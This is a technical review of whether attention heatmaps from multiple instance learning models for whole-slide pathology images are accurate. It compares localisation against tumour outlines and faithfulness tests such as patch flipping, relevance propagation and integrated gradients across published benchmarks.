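| Image | Weight | Own score | Contribution | True evidence for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | +2 | +0.56 | +1 |
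| 6 | 0.27 | +2 | +0.54 | +1 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0.05 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +0.50, so the model correctly predicts class 1. Its weights also separate the relevant digits from the irrelevant ones without a mistake. But the highest weight belongs to the 5, the only image that counts against the prediction.

For class 1, the two supporting images rank second and third by weight, with precisions of 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.58. The 5 should come last but comes first, so it is sixth in the reversed ranking, with a precision of 1/6. The AUPRC-2 is the mean of 0.58 and 0.17, or about 0.38. For class 0, the evidence changes sign but the weights stay the same, and the AUPRC-2 is 0.66. The average over both classes is 0.52, compared with 0.47 for a random ordering of these six images. The signed contributions have an AUPRC-2 of 1 for both classes.

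Adjacent Pairs is hard for a different reason. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) points out that ABMIL gives an item the same raw attention score whatever else is in the bag. Its ranking of an image of a 4 against an image of a 0 is therefore the same with or without a 3 in the bag, although the 4 matters only if a 3 is present. TransMIL can take other items into account, but its attention scored no better (0.60). The models also solved this task less well, with an AUC of 0.88 for ABMIL, which may explain some of the shortfall in every row. Even a faithful explanation of a model that has not fully learned the rule will not match evidence scores derived from that rule.

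### The same accuracy with different attention

The AUPRC-2 measure penalises attention for having no sign. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, asked an easier question, namely whether the items that matter get higher weights than those that don't. They used three rules:

- **MIL:** the bag is positive if it contains any item from population 1.
- **AND:** it is positive if it contains items from both population 1 and population 2. Haab and colleagues compare this to two groups of tumour cells that support each other's growth.
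- **XOR:** it is positive if it contains items from exactly one of the two.

Another population was always irrelevant. Each bag held 250 items, which were vectors of four random numbers, handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. For each of the nine combinations, Haab and colleagues selected the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times with different random seeds. On positive bags, they used AUC to measure how well attention ranked important items above unimportant ones, so a model can score well even if its attention does not show whether an item counts for or against the label.

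The last three columns below give the share of cases in which the attention AUC was 0.65 or lower. The first is for single models, and the other two are for attention averaged over 20 models, drawn either from one configuration or from several.

| Items | Rule | Mean attention AUC | Single model | 20 models, one configuration | 20 models, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | MIL | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
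| Vectors | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Vectors | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | MIL | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | MIL | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention was misleading in only a few percent of models under the standard MIL rule. It was misleading more often when the label depended on two populations, and most often for the AND rule on vectors. Even where attention succeeded, average scores of about 0.7 to 0.85 mean that many unimportant items ranked above important ones.

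The variation between training runs is more worrying, because a researcher usually trains one model and publishes its heatmap. Haab and colleagues took the most accurate tenth of each configuration's runs and compared the best and worst attention AUC among them. For the XOR rule on digits, the gap was 0.06 in one configuration and 0.83 in another. On the vectors with the MIL rule, every run of the selected configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the gap was as large as 0.74. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the worst of those runs scored 0.26 or less. Its weights were informative but reversed, with the deciding items mostly weighted below the irrelevant ones.

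This is possible because an item with a low weight still contributes to the bag vector. Suppose half the items in a positive bag are from population 1 and each gets half the weight of an irrelevant item. Population 1 then makes up a third of the bag vector, compared with none of it in a negative bag. A head can easily separate the two bags, although every deciding item has a lower weight than every irrelevant one.

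Choosing the most accurate model does not reliably give good attention weights either. The correlation between validation accuracy and attention quality was close to zero on the cells and weak at best on the digits. It was substantial only for the AND (0.50) and XOR (0.65) rules on vectors.

Averaging the attention of 20 models helped a good deal. With models from several configurations, the misleading cases disappeared in seven of the nine combinations and remained only under the AND rule. Averaging within one configuration was less reliable, and Haab and colleagues report that it failed badly for some configurations. The average may be a better guide to which items determine the label, but it does not describe how any one of the 20 models reached its prediction, so someone checking a particular model before using it would still need an explanation of that model.

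### Whether bag labels can teach item labels

Better training would help only if the bag labels contain enough information to identify the deciding items and the model is built to use that information. Raff and Holt (2023) tested the second condition in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* with "algorithmic unit tests", artificial datasets that expose models breaking the standard MIL assumption.

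In the basic test, every bag contains background items, and positive bags also contain one to four positive items. During training, every negative bag also contains a decoy, an item very different from all the others. At test time, the decoy is in the positive bags instead. This should not affect the predictions, because the standard assumption is that a bag is positive exactly when it contains a positive item. But two rules fit the training data perfectly: "positive if there is a positive item" and "positive if there is no decoy". The second is easier to learn and gives the wrong answer on the test bags.

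Raff and Holt's theorem is that a model has broken the assumption if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test. They prove this by listing the rules that could separate the training bags and observing that only the decoy rule reverses at test time.

The pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues, which ABMIL is built on, and TransMIL both had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.0 in the test, meaning that each scored every positive test bag below every negative one. Of the neural networks tested, only mi-Net and CausalMIL passed, both with a test AUC of 1.0. The older mi-Net scores each item and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL was designed around the standard assumption.

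Raff and Holt's result matters for heatmaps, although they did not examine attention weights. A model that has learned the decoy rule classifies a training bag as positive because something is missing from it. A heatmap would still highlight an item in the bag, even though no item is the reason for the prediction.

The test shows what these architectures can learn, but such a perfect decoy would be unusual in slides, so it does not show what they usually learn from them. In a second test, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of item. The training data included the same decoy, but the pooling layer learned the right rule and reached a test AUC of 1.0, while mi-Net scored 0.0. A model restricted to the standard assumption cannot represent a rule that needs two kinds of evidence, which is a serious drawback if recognizing a mutation from tissue requires both.

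Bag labels can contain too little information for any model to identify the deciding items. Sabato and Tishby (2011) give an example in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*. If every bag contains one positive and one negative item, all the bags are positive, and no amount of data reveals which item is which. Similarly, if a tumour and a certain kind of inflammation only ever occurred together, slide labels could not show which was the cancer.

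Learning item labels from bag labels is easier if the items in a bag are statistically independent. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai for this case. If we copy each bag's label onto its items, the labels from negative bags are all correct and those from positive bags are wrong at random, so a method that tolerates this kind of noise can learn the true item labels. Sabato and Tishby consider independence implausible in practice because a bag usually describes an object with internal structure. This objection applies to tissue, which has such structure.

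Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, examine how the type of pooling affects whether a method is learnable for single items. Under the standard definition they use, a method is learnable if, given enough data, it is very likely to come close to the best rule available to it. They conclude that attention pooling does not guarantee learnability for single items, because it multiplies each item's vector by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Conjunctive pooling meets their conditions because it first makes a prediction for each item and then takes the weighted average of the predictions.

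Neither conclusion should be taken too literally. With a linear head, the two kinds of pooling give exactly the same bag score, because the weights sum to one:

$$\mathbf{c}^\top \sum_k a_k \mathbf{h}_k + b = \sum_k a_k (\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{h}_k + b)$$

For such a model, the only difference is which number one reads as the item's prediction. The bracketed expression on the right is such a prediction, but $a_k$ is not. Sabato and Tishby's counterexample also applies to conjunctive pooling, since identical bag labels give it nothing to learn from either. The positive theorem therefore needs conditions on the data that a set of slides may not meet.

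### From digits to tissue

Unlike a digit, which is a complete object with one correct name, a patch is a fragment of tissue. Hense and colleagues note that a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look alike at the scale of a patch, so even a perfect reader of single patches could not assign the true evidence. Digit bags also have no spatial layout. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) uses artificial bags that are more like tissue because their items are related, and compares ABMIL with TransMIL and with a method that smooths each item's vector towards those of its neighbours. But the experimenter still has to decide how the items are related.

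The artificial bags also differ from slides in size and in the proportion of important items. The bags in these experiments hold between about 10 and 400 items, while a slide has about 10,000 patches. In the MIL task of Haab and colleagues, about half the items in a positive bag were important. They report that their results held for other proportions except in extreme cases, such as when one population made up a very small share of the bag. A slide with a single tiny metastasis is one of these extreme cases.

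For these reasons, the failure rates do not carry over to pathology. They depend heavily on the labelling rule. Even when the items were all vectors, attention was misleading in 5% of models under the MIL rule and 69% under the AND rule. For a mutation or a viral infection, nobody knows which rule links the tissue to the label.

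## Whether high attention falls on tumour that pathologists have outlined

Localisation is how well a heatmap's high-scoring patches match the tissue that pathologists have outlined. For metastases, researchers can check real heatmaps against these outlines, much as they checked the artificial bags. The test does not use the model's prediction, so a heatmap can pass even if the model gets the slide wrong.

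### How to score a heatmap against an outline

Papers use several measures, and these can rank the same two heatmaps in opposite orders.

Patch-level AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on how the patches are ranked, so it needs no threshold.

Overlap measures do need a threshold. If $M$ is the set of patches above it and $T$ is the set of tumour patches, the Dice score is

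$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap T|}{|M| + |T|}$$

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no patches. When the units are patches, it equals the F1 score.

The CAMELYON16 challenge, the competition the dataset comes from, counted tumours instead of patches. Its FROC (free-response receiver operating characteristic) score is computed from a list of points, each with a confidence. A point inside an outline counts as finding that tumour, and a point outside every outline counts as a false detection. The score is the average share of tumours found at six permitted rates of false detections, from a quarter to eight per slide.

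For example, a slide might have 10,000 patches and three tumours of 400, 80 and 20 patches. After thresholding, attention map A marks ten patches inside each tumour, and attention map B marks all of the largest tumour. Neither marks healthy tissue.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches marked | 30 | 400 |
| Share of tumour patches marked | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Dice | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Tumours found | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

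Map A finds every tumour but has a very poor Dice score, whereas map B has a good Dice score but misses two tumours. The patch AUC of map A depends on scores below the threshold. It is 1 if the other 470 tumour patches all rank above the healthy tissue, and 0.53 if they are scattered at random among the healthy patches.

AUC can also be high when most of the tissue marked by the attention map is healthy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patches are tumour, and the map, at a given threshold, marks 80 of them along with 5% of the healthy patches. The AUC will probably be close to 0.9, but 495 of the 575 marked patches are healthy and the Dice score is 0.24.

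Healthy slides have no tumour patches to rank, so an average over tumour slides does not measure falsely high attention on healthy ones. Pooling the patches of all slides includes the healthy slides, but large tumours then dominate the result. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, CAMELYON16 slides have up to about 20,000 tumour patches each. In a pooled AUC, a slide with that many counts as much as 2,000 slides with ten tumour patches each.

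### Large metastases

High attention matches outlined tumour most closely in lymph nodes with large metastases. In the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, ABMIL's precision-recall score was high enough that, given how scarce tumour is in CAMELYON16, its patch AUC must have been above about 0.9. This fits the tumour borders that Lu and colleagues saw in CLAM's heatmaps.

Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Sm*, measured how well ten models localised tumour on CAMELYON16. With an encoder pretrained on pathology images, CLAM reached an F1 score of 0.82 and ABMIL 0.77. Histograms of the attention values showed that CLAM gave healthy patches low values but spread tumour patches almost evenly over the whole range. A patch with high attention is therefore probably tumour, but one with low attention may well be tumour too.

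These results fit the way training raises attention on tumour patches, since a large metastasis supplies thousands of similar patches. The heatmap from a model with figures like these is a reasonable way to find a large metastasis quickly.

The results in the same comparison were weaker on prostate biopsies. On 10,503 slides from the PANDA dataset, ABMIL had a patch AUC of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.60, and CLAM had 0.73 and 0.57. Both models still classified the slides well, with AUCs of 0.93 for ABMIL and 0.89 for CLAM.

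### Why published figures differ

Most papers test on the official CAMELYON16 test slides, but their figures for the same model differ widely. The encoder is a major reason. Castro-Macías and colleagues repeated their comparison with four encoders, three pretrained on everyday photographs and one on pathology patches:

| Encoder | ABMIL slide AUC | ABMIL patch AUC | ABMIL patch F1 | CLAM slide AUC | CLAM patch AUC | CLAM patch F1 |
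|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B-32, photographs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ResNet50, pathology | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

CLAM's patch AUC ranges from below chance to 0.85. With the ViT-B-32 encoder, CLAM classified slides better than any other model in the comparison, but a random tumour patch was slightly more likely to rank below a random healthy patch than above it. The F1 score of 0.37 suggests that some tumour patches ranked near the top, while many others ranked below the healthy tissue.

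The reverse also occurs. The DTFD-MIL model had a patch AUC of 0.95 with the ResNet50 trained on photographs, but a slide AUC of only 0.72. Slide accuracy is therefore a poor guide to localisation in either direction, as it was for the artificial bags. (With the pathology encoder, the patch AUC of DTFD-MIL appears as 0.884 in two of the paper's tables and 0.984 in another, so its rank there is uncertain.)

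Patch AUC also varies with the training split. Castro-Macías and colleagues trained each model on five splits of the training slides. Across these splits, ABMIL's patch AUC had a standard deviation of 0.06 with the pathology encoder and 0.13 with the ResNet50 trained on photographs. A difference of 0.1 between two papers could therefore come from the split alone.

Every F1 score depends on the threshold, and in this comparison each model had its own, chosen on the validation slides. Someone looking at a heatmap has no such threshold. They see a colour scale that the software stretches to fit each slide, so the overlap they see may be worse than the published score suggests.

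The choice of measure matters most for models that share information between patches. With the pathology encoder, TransMIL had a patch AUC of 0.78, not far below ABMIL's, but an F1 score of only 0.13. The histograms show that TransMIL gave low attention to both tumour and healthy patches. Chraki and colleagues found the same weakness using the precision-recall curve, so two groups agree that TransMIL's attention is a poor map of tumour even when its slide AUC is 0.97 or higher.

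### Missed tumour

Attention most often fails by covering only part of a tumour. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten patches with the highest weights held more than 85% of an ABMIL model's total attention on each of three datasets, with 87% on CAMELYON16. If a slide has 10,000 patches and ten of them hold 87% of the attention, the other 9,990 have an average weight of about 0.000013, compared with 0.0001 if all weights were equal. Those ten patches can cover only a small part of a tumour that spans several thousand.

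The tumour patches that get low attention may also look different from those that get high attention. Zhang and colleagues plotted the tumour patches from one CAMELYON16 slide by the similarity of their vectors and saw two clusters. ABMIL gave above-average weight mainly to one of them. A pathologist who studied only the high-attention patches on that slide would get a false idea of what the tumour looks like.

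Their ABMIL model had an FROC score of 0.40, which means its heatmap located about 40% of the metastases, averaged over the six permitted rates of false detections. This is much lower than the patch AUCs and F1 scores above, partly because a small metastasis counts as much as a large one.

Pathologists call a metastasis more than 2 mm across a macrometastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 mm a micrometastasis, and smaller deposits isolated tumour cells. At 20× magnification, a 256-pixel patch is roughly 0.13 mm wide, so isolated tumour cells may occupy one or two patches among thousands. In *Diagnose Like a Pathologist* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a CLAM heatmap of one CAMELYON16 slide captured most of the macrometastasis but did poorly on the micrometastases and isolated tumour cells. It also marked much healthy tissue.

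A difference in encoders may explain why that last finding seems to contradict the histograms, in which CLAM gave healthy patches low attention. Xiong and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained on photographs, while the histograms come from models with a pathology encoder. With a photograph-trained ResNet50, CLAM's patch AUC was only 0.56 in the *Sm* comparison, so one would expect many false hot regions.

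### Hot regions without tumour

In the three healthy slides Zhang and colleagues show, ABMIL's attention was concentrated on particular tissue such as fat. They warn that a reader could conclude that only the fat is normal and that the rest of the tissue is irrelevant to the label. A reader who expects red to mean tumour could make the worse mistake of taking healthy tissue for tumour.

Afonso and colleagues' model detected lung tumours on frozen sections with an AUC of 0.97, but its high attention often fell along the edges of the tissue. The tumour may have been at the edges, or the model may have given more attention to patches that include some empty background, which were common because frozen sections tend to crack. Afonso and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right without tumour outlines or a pathologist's review, and they left that check to future work.

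*DTFD-MIL* replaced the attention weight with a tumour probability for each patch to try to remove false hot regions. This probability comes from applying softmax across the two classes to the signed patch signal, which already includes the attention weight. Judged by eye on parts of five CAMELYON16 slides, the probability maps matched the pathologists' outlines better than the attention maps did and showed most of the false hot regions as negative.

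The printed figures exaggerate the advantage of the probability maps over the attention maps, because the researchers removed patches with a probability near 0.5 from the probability maps but did not clean the attention maps in the same way. A patch with a negligible attention weight has almost no signal for either class, so its probability is close to 0.5. This cleaning does not explain why false hot regions turned negative, since those regions had high attention and lacked only a sign to show which class they supported. The probability maps also don't help much with missed tumour, because a tumour patch that received almost no attention still has a probability near 0.5.

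Results from the DTFD-MIL classifier also show that the method that maps tumour best need not pick the most useful patches for classification. DTFD-MIL randomly divides a slide's patches into smaller bags (five on CAMELYON16), trains an ABMIL model on them with the slide's label, and passes a vector from each bag to a second ABMIL model. The slide AUC was 0.907 when it passed on the patch with the highest tumour probability and 0.945 when it passed on the patch with the highest attention. In a bag without tumour, the patch with the highest tumour probability is the most misleading one, whereas the patch with the highest attention may be clearly normal tissue. Passing on the patches with the highest and lowest tumour probability together raised the AUC from 0.907 to 0.941, which supports this explanation.

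### Spreading attention and smoothing it

ACMIL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, spreads attention over more patches in two ways. It trains several sets of attention weights, five in the best setting, and penalises similarity between them so that each can pick up a different kind of tumour patch. The final heatmap is the average of these sets. During training, it also zeroes the weights of the top ten patches at random and shares their attention among the rest, which forces the model to learn from other patches.

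The random masking reduced the share of attention on the top ten patches in CAMELYON16 from 87% to about 60%. In the printed examples, ACMIL's attention covered more of each tumour, and more kinds of normal tissue on healthy slides. With a pathology encoder, slide AUC rose from 0.945 to 0.974. But the FROC score rose only from 0.399 to 0.423, so the broader maps located few additional tumours. Covering more of a tumour that has already been detected increases the overlap with the pathologists' outline but does not raise FROC.

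Castro-Macías and colleagues observe that a patch usually has the same label as its neighbours. Their operator, Sm, therefore repeatedly blends each patch's values with those of adjacent patches while pulling the result back towards the original values. By default, it does this to the patch vectors before attention pooling.

On CAMELYON16 with the pathology encoder, Sm raised ABMIL's patch AUC from 0.82 to 0.96, its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.84 and its slide AUC from 0.956 to 0.976. The gain in patch AUC was smaller with the other encoders, between 0.02 and 0.12. Sm did not improve results on head CT scans, where the items are slices in a simple sequence.

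The effect of smoothing depended on where it was applied. Smoothing the attention scores themselves left the patch AUC at 0.82, so the gain did not come only from a smoother attention map. Cleaner patch vectors are a plausible cause. A different approach, which only penalised uneven attention during training, reached a patch AUC of 0.98, so the assumption that neighbouring patches share a label probably matters more than this particular smoothing operator.

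Smoothing makes attention harder to interpret because, as with TransMIL's self-attention, the weight at one position no longer reflects that patch alone. This hardly matters inside a large metastasis, but when a deposit fills only a single patch, smoothing mixes its signal with that of the healthy tissue around it. The published averages do not show whether Sm helps or harms the detection of such deposits.

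### Review by eye

Many papers judge heatmaps by looking at a few of them. Xiong and colleagues' comparison uses one slide, and *DTFD-MIL* uses parts of five. Zhang and colleagues show six slides in their main figure, which they selected to bring out the differences between the two methods. Such pictures prove that a failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens or how often a heatmap is right.

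Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) report a larger review in *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can progress through dysplasia (abnormal, precancerous growth) to cancer. The team trained CLAM models on 3,528 biopsy slides from 790 patients, using 19 pathology encoders and one encoder trained on photographs. The models sorted slides into normal tissue, Barrett's without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia, and cancer.

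A pathologist examined heatmaps from the five models that agreed best with the diagnoses, looking at the same four slides for each model, one per class. The models highlighted some but not all of the relevant tissue. The pathologist had helped make the cohort's original diagnoses, so one person's judgement may have influenced both the labels and the review.

Pathologists separately scored 35 heatmaps from the five models for how well they matched the diagnostic tissue, giving a mean of 3.5 out of 5 (standard deviation 1.0). The pathologists noted too little attention to dysplasia and too much to dead tissue, inflammation, fibrin (a protein in blood clots) and connective tissue. In some misclassified slides, attention still fell on relevant tissue. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that in these cases the models located the relevant tissue but misclassified it.

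A score of 3.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If cancer fills most of a biopsy, even a random map will highlight a lot of cancer. Mixing in heatmaps from untrained models, without telling the reviewers which is which, would show how high a meaningless map scores. Having the reviewers mark the diagnostic tissue before they saw any heatmap would also help, because it is easy to find a reason for a highlighted region after the fact. The review covered only the five models that agreed best with the diagnoses, so the other encoders might have done worse.

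### When pathologists disagree

The pathologists who scored the 35 heatmaps agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.81), where 1 is perfect agreement. This value is for the average of all the reviewers' scores, and a single reviewer's scores are less reliable. With three reviewers, for example, an averaged value of 0.65 corresponds to about 0.38 for one reviewer. A paper that relies on one pathologist's opinion of its heatmaps might therefore have reported a different result if another pathologist had scored them.

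Outlines also vary between pathologists. If one pathologist outlines a tumour as 500 patches, another outlines it as 450, and the outlines share 400, the Dice score between them is 0.84. A heatmap that scores 0.84 against the first outline agrees with that pathologist as well as the second pathologist does. A score of 0.95 would mostly mean that the heatmap reproduces the first pathologist's outlining habits.

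Disagreement about the border affects small tumours most. About 10% of the patches in a square tumour of 40 by 40 patches lie on the border, compared with 75% in a tumour of 4 by 4 patches. The rule for patches that are only partly tumour can therefore change the score of a small metastasis considerably, even if the pathologists agree on the outline.

On CAMELYON16 these effects are probably modest for large metastases, because the annotators had a tumour-specific stain to guide them. Dysplasia in Barrett's oesophagus is a harder case, because even specialists often disagree about whether it is present and how severe it is. Kazemi and colleagues' models mostly confused the same neighbouring categories. Their combined model recognised 52% of the dysplasia slides, compared with 84% of the slides showing Barrett's without dysplasia. If experts cannot agree on whether a slide contains dysplasia,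 an outline of the dysplasia is not a firm standard for judging a heatmap. Mutations have no lesion to outline, so researchers have to compare heatmaps with other evidence, such as gene activity measured across the tissue.

### What a good match leaves open

Even when a heatmap matches a reliable outline, it shows only where attention was high, not which property of the tumour the model used.

One such property is the arrangement of the tissue. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* tested this by keeping every patch vector and shuffling the patches' positions on the slide. The AUC of several models, including TransMIL, hardly changed on breast cancer subtyping, where the tumour's growth pattern helps to define the subtype. Some of the growth pattern is visible inside a single patch, so these models may still have used some of it. But a pathologist who saw a heatmap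 centred on the tumour could easily conclude that the model had used the tumour's architecture, even though its accuracy barely depended on how the patches fitted together.

A model can also attend to the tumour and rely on something unrelated to the disease. Suppose most of the cancer slides in a training set come from a hospital whose haematoxylin is slightly darker. The difference is easiest to see where nuclei are densely packed, as they often are in tumour. Two models could have the same attention weights, with 90% of the attention on the tumour, while one responds to the shape of the nuclei and the other to the shade of the stain. They would have the same patch AUC, Dice score and FROC score, but the one that responds to stain could fail on cancer slides from any other hospital. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the patches and measure what happens to the prediction.

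## Whether the attention ranking matches the order in which patches matter to the model

Faithfulness is the agreement between patch scores and the patches' measured effect on the model's output. Researchers test it by changing the patches and measuring how the output changes. The test needs no outlines, so they can run it on any slide, even one labelled with a mutation. However, it doesn't show whether the model relies on medically relevant features, since a faithful heatmap will highlight the stain if the model relies on its shade.

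### Patch flipping

Researchers call the usual test patch flipping. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues run it on each slide and each heatmap as follows:

1. Rank the slide's patches by their heatmap score and split them into 100 groups, so that the first group holds the top 1%.
2. Remove the top group, run the model on the remaining patches and record the output. Then remove the next group as well, and continue until no patches are left. For the empty slide, the model receives an array of zeros.
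3. Start again with the full slide and remove the groups in the opposite order, from the bottom of the ranking.
4. Average the outputs along each curve and subtract the top-first average from the bottom-first average.

If $f$ is the model's output and $X_m$ is the slide after the removal of $m$ groups, the result is

$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m^{\text{bottom first}}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m^{\text{top first}})$$

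Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the two curves. With a faithful ranking, the output falls early when the top groups are removed first and late when the bottom groups are, so the area is large. A random ranking scores zero on average, because every order is as likely as its reverse.

In the three-patch slide used earlier to separate weight from contribution, the fat has an attention weight of 0.60 and an own score of −0.5, the tumour 0.25 and +6, and the inflamed tissue 0.15 and −2. The table gives the predicted probability as patches are removed one at a time, first in order of attention weight and then in order of the patches' own scores.

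| Patches removed | By attention, top first | By attention, bottom first | By own score, top first | By own score, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The area between the curves is 0.03 for attention and 0.34 for the model's own patch scores. Attention does badly because it ranks patches of fat first, and removing them makes the model more confident.

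Chraki and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. When they removed patches from correctly predicted slides in order of ABMIL's attention, the model's confidence did not fall steadily, although it should if the most important patches are removed first.

### The scores that compete with attention

Three other ways of scoring patches do well in these tests, and each has a simple relation to the ABMIL formulas.

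**Single-patch prediction** applies the "single image" score from the digit bags to patches. For ABMIL with a linear head, it equals the patch's own score $s_k$ plus the bias, so the patch's attention weight on the full slide does not affect it.

**Integrated gradients** scales all the patch vectors up from zero to their actual values and measures, along the way, how strongly the output responds to each entry. With $\mathbf{X}$ for the matrix of patch vectors and $x_{kd}$ for entry $d$ of patch $k$, the patch's score is

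$$\sum_d x_{kd} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha \mathbf{X})}{\partial x_{kd}} \, d\alpha$$

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied, so the total stays the same. Hense and colleagues adapted the method to MIL by treating the attention weights as constants on the way back. Entry $d$ of patch $k$ then receives the fraction $a_k h_{kd} / \sum_i a_i h_{id}$ of whatever entry $d$ of the slide vector holds. With a linear head, that entry holds $c_d \sum_i a_i h_{id}$. The sums cancel, and adding up over $d$ leaves

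$$\sum_d a_k \, c_d \, h_{kd} = a_k s_k$$

For this simple model, relevance propagation gives the same contribution as the earlier algebra. For TransMIL, it also has to trace the score back through the self-attention layers, where the contribution can't be calculated so simply.

The most direct score for a patch is the change in the model's output when only that patch is removed. Neither of the benchmarks below includes it. Computing it generally takes one model run per patch, which is too slow for general use on slides with 10,000 patches. For ABMIL with a linear head, however, the deletion formula gives the score without any reruns.

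### Four classification tasks

Hense and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2024, with ABMIL and TransMIL on four tasks: metastasis detection on CAMELYON16, lung cancer subtyping, HPV status in head and neck cancer, and TP53 mutation in lung adenocarcinoma. On correctly classified slides, they removed patches from the top of the ranking only and plotted the probability of the correct class as patches were removed. They measured the area under this curve. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell faster.

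| Score | Metastasis, ABMIL | Lung subtype, ABMIL | HPV, ABMIL | TP53, ABMIL | Metastasis, TransMIL | Lung subtype, TransMIL | HPV, TransMIL | TP53, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single patch | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
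| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Relevance propagation had the lowest, and therefore best, area in every column. Attention beat the random ranking in every column, but by very different margins. For ABMIL on CAMELYON16, the area was 0.94 for random, 0.65 for attention and 0.51 for relevance propagation, so attention achieved about two thirds of relevance propagation's improvement over random. On HPV status, it achieved little more than a tenth. Hense and colleagues report that the difference between attention and random on HPV status was one of only two in their tests that were not significant.

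The alternatives to attention also performed inconsistently. For TransMIL, integrated gradients did no better than random on three of the four tasks, and single-patch prediction did worse than attention on TP53.

The average area of 0.65 for attention with ABMIL on CAMELYON16 does not describe a typical slide in this table. The standard deviation across slides was 0.46, and the maximum possible for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.48, so nearly every slide must have scored close to 0 or close to 1.

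Tumour-free slides, which make up 60% of the collection, probably explain the split. Removing any patches from such a slide leaves only normal tissue, so the model still confidently predicts "negative". If this explanation is right, removing the highest-attention patches from slides with tumour must have destroyed the prediction almost at once, and 0.65 greatly understates how well attention orders the patches on those slides. Separate averages for slides with and without tumour would settle this.

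### Sixty settings

The 2026 benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, some of whom were on the 2024 team, is much broader. It covers ten prediction tasks: the same four classification tasks, two regression tasks (the activity of one gene, and the HRD score, which measures defective DNA repair) and four survival tasks. Each task was combined with two encoders and three architectures, for 60 settings in total. The third architecture, MambaMIL, processes the patches as a sequence before attention pooling. The test used both directions of removal and all the test slides, including those the model had misclassified.

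One study ranked six scoring methods and a random ranking on every slide, from 1 (most faithful) to 7. Single-patch prediction had the best mean rank, 1.8, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Since the seven ranks add up to 28, these three methods and the random ranking averaged 5.3, which places attention near chance.

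Ranks show how often one method beats another but not by how much, so the team also computed effect sizes for every pair of methods. These split the methods into the same two groups, with a large gap between them. Single-patch prediction, relevance propagation and integrated gradients were in one group, and attention was in the other with the simple gradient methods and the random ranking.

Attention came closer to the leaders in classification. In two settings, both on CAMELYON16, its difference from integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

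The best method depended mostly on the architecture. Single-patch prediction was best for ABMIL and MambaMIL, and relevance propagation was best for TransMIL. This fits how the models work, since a patch's effect in TransMIL depends on what else is on the slide, which single-patch prediction cannot capture.

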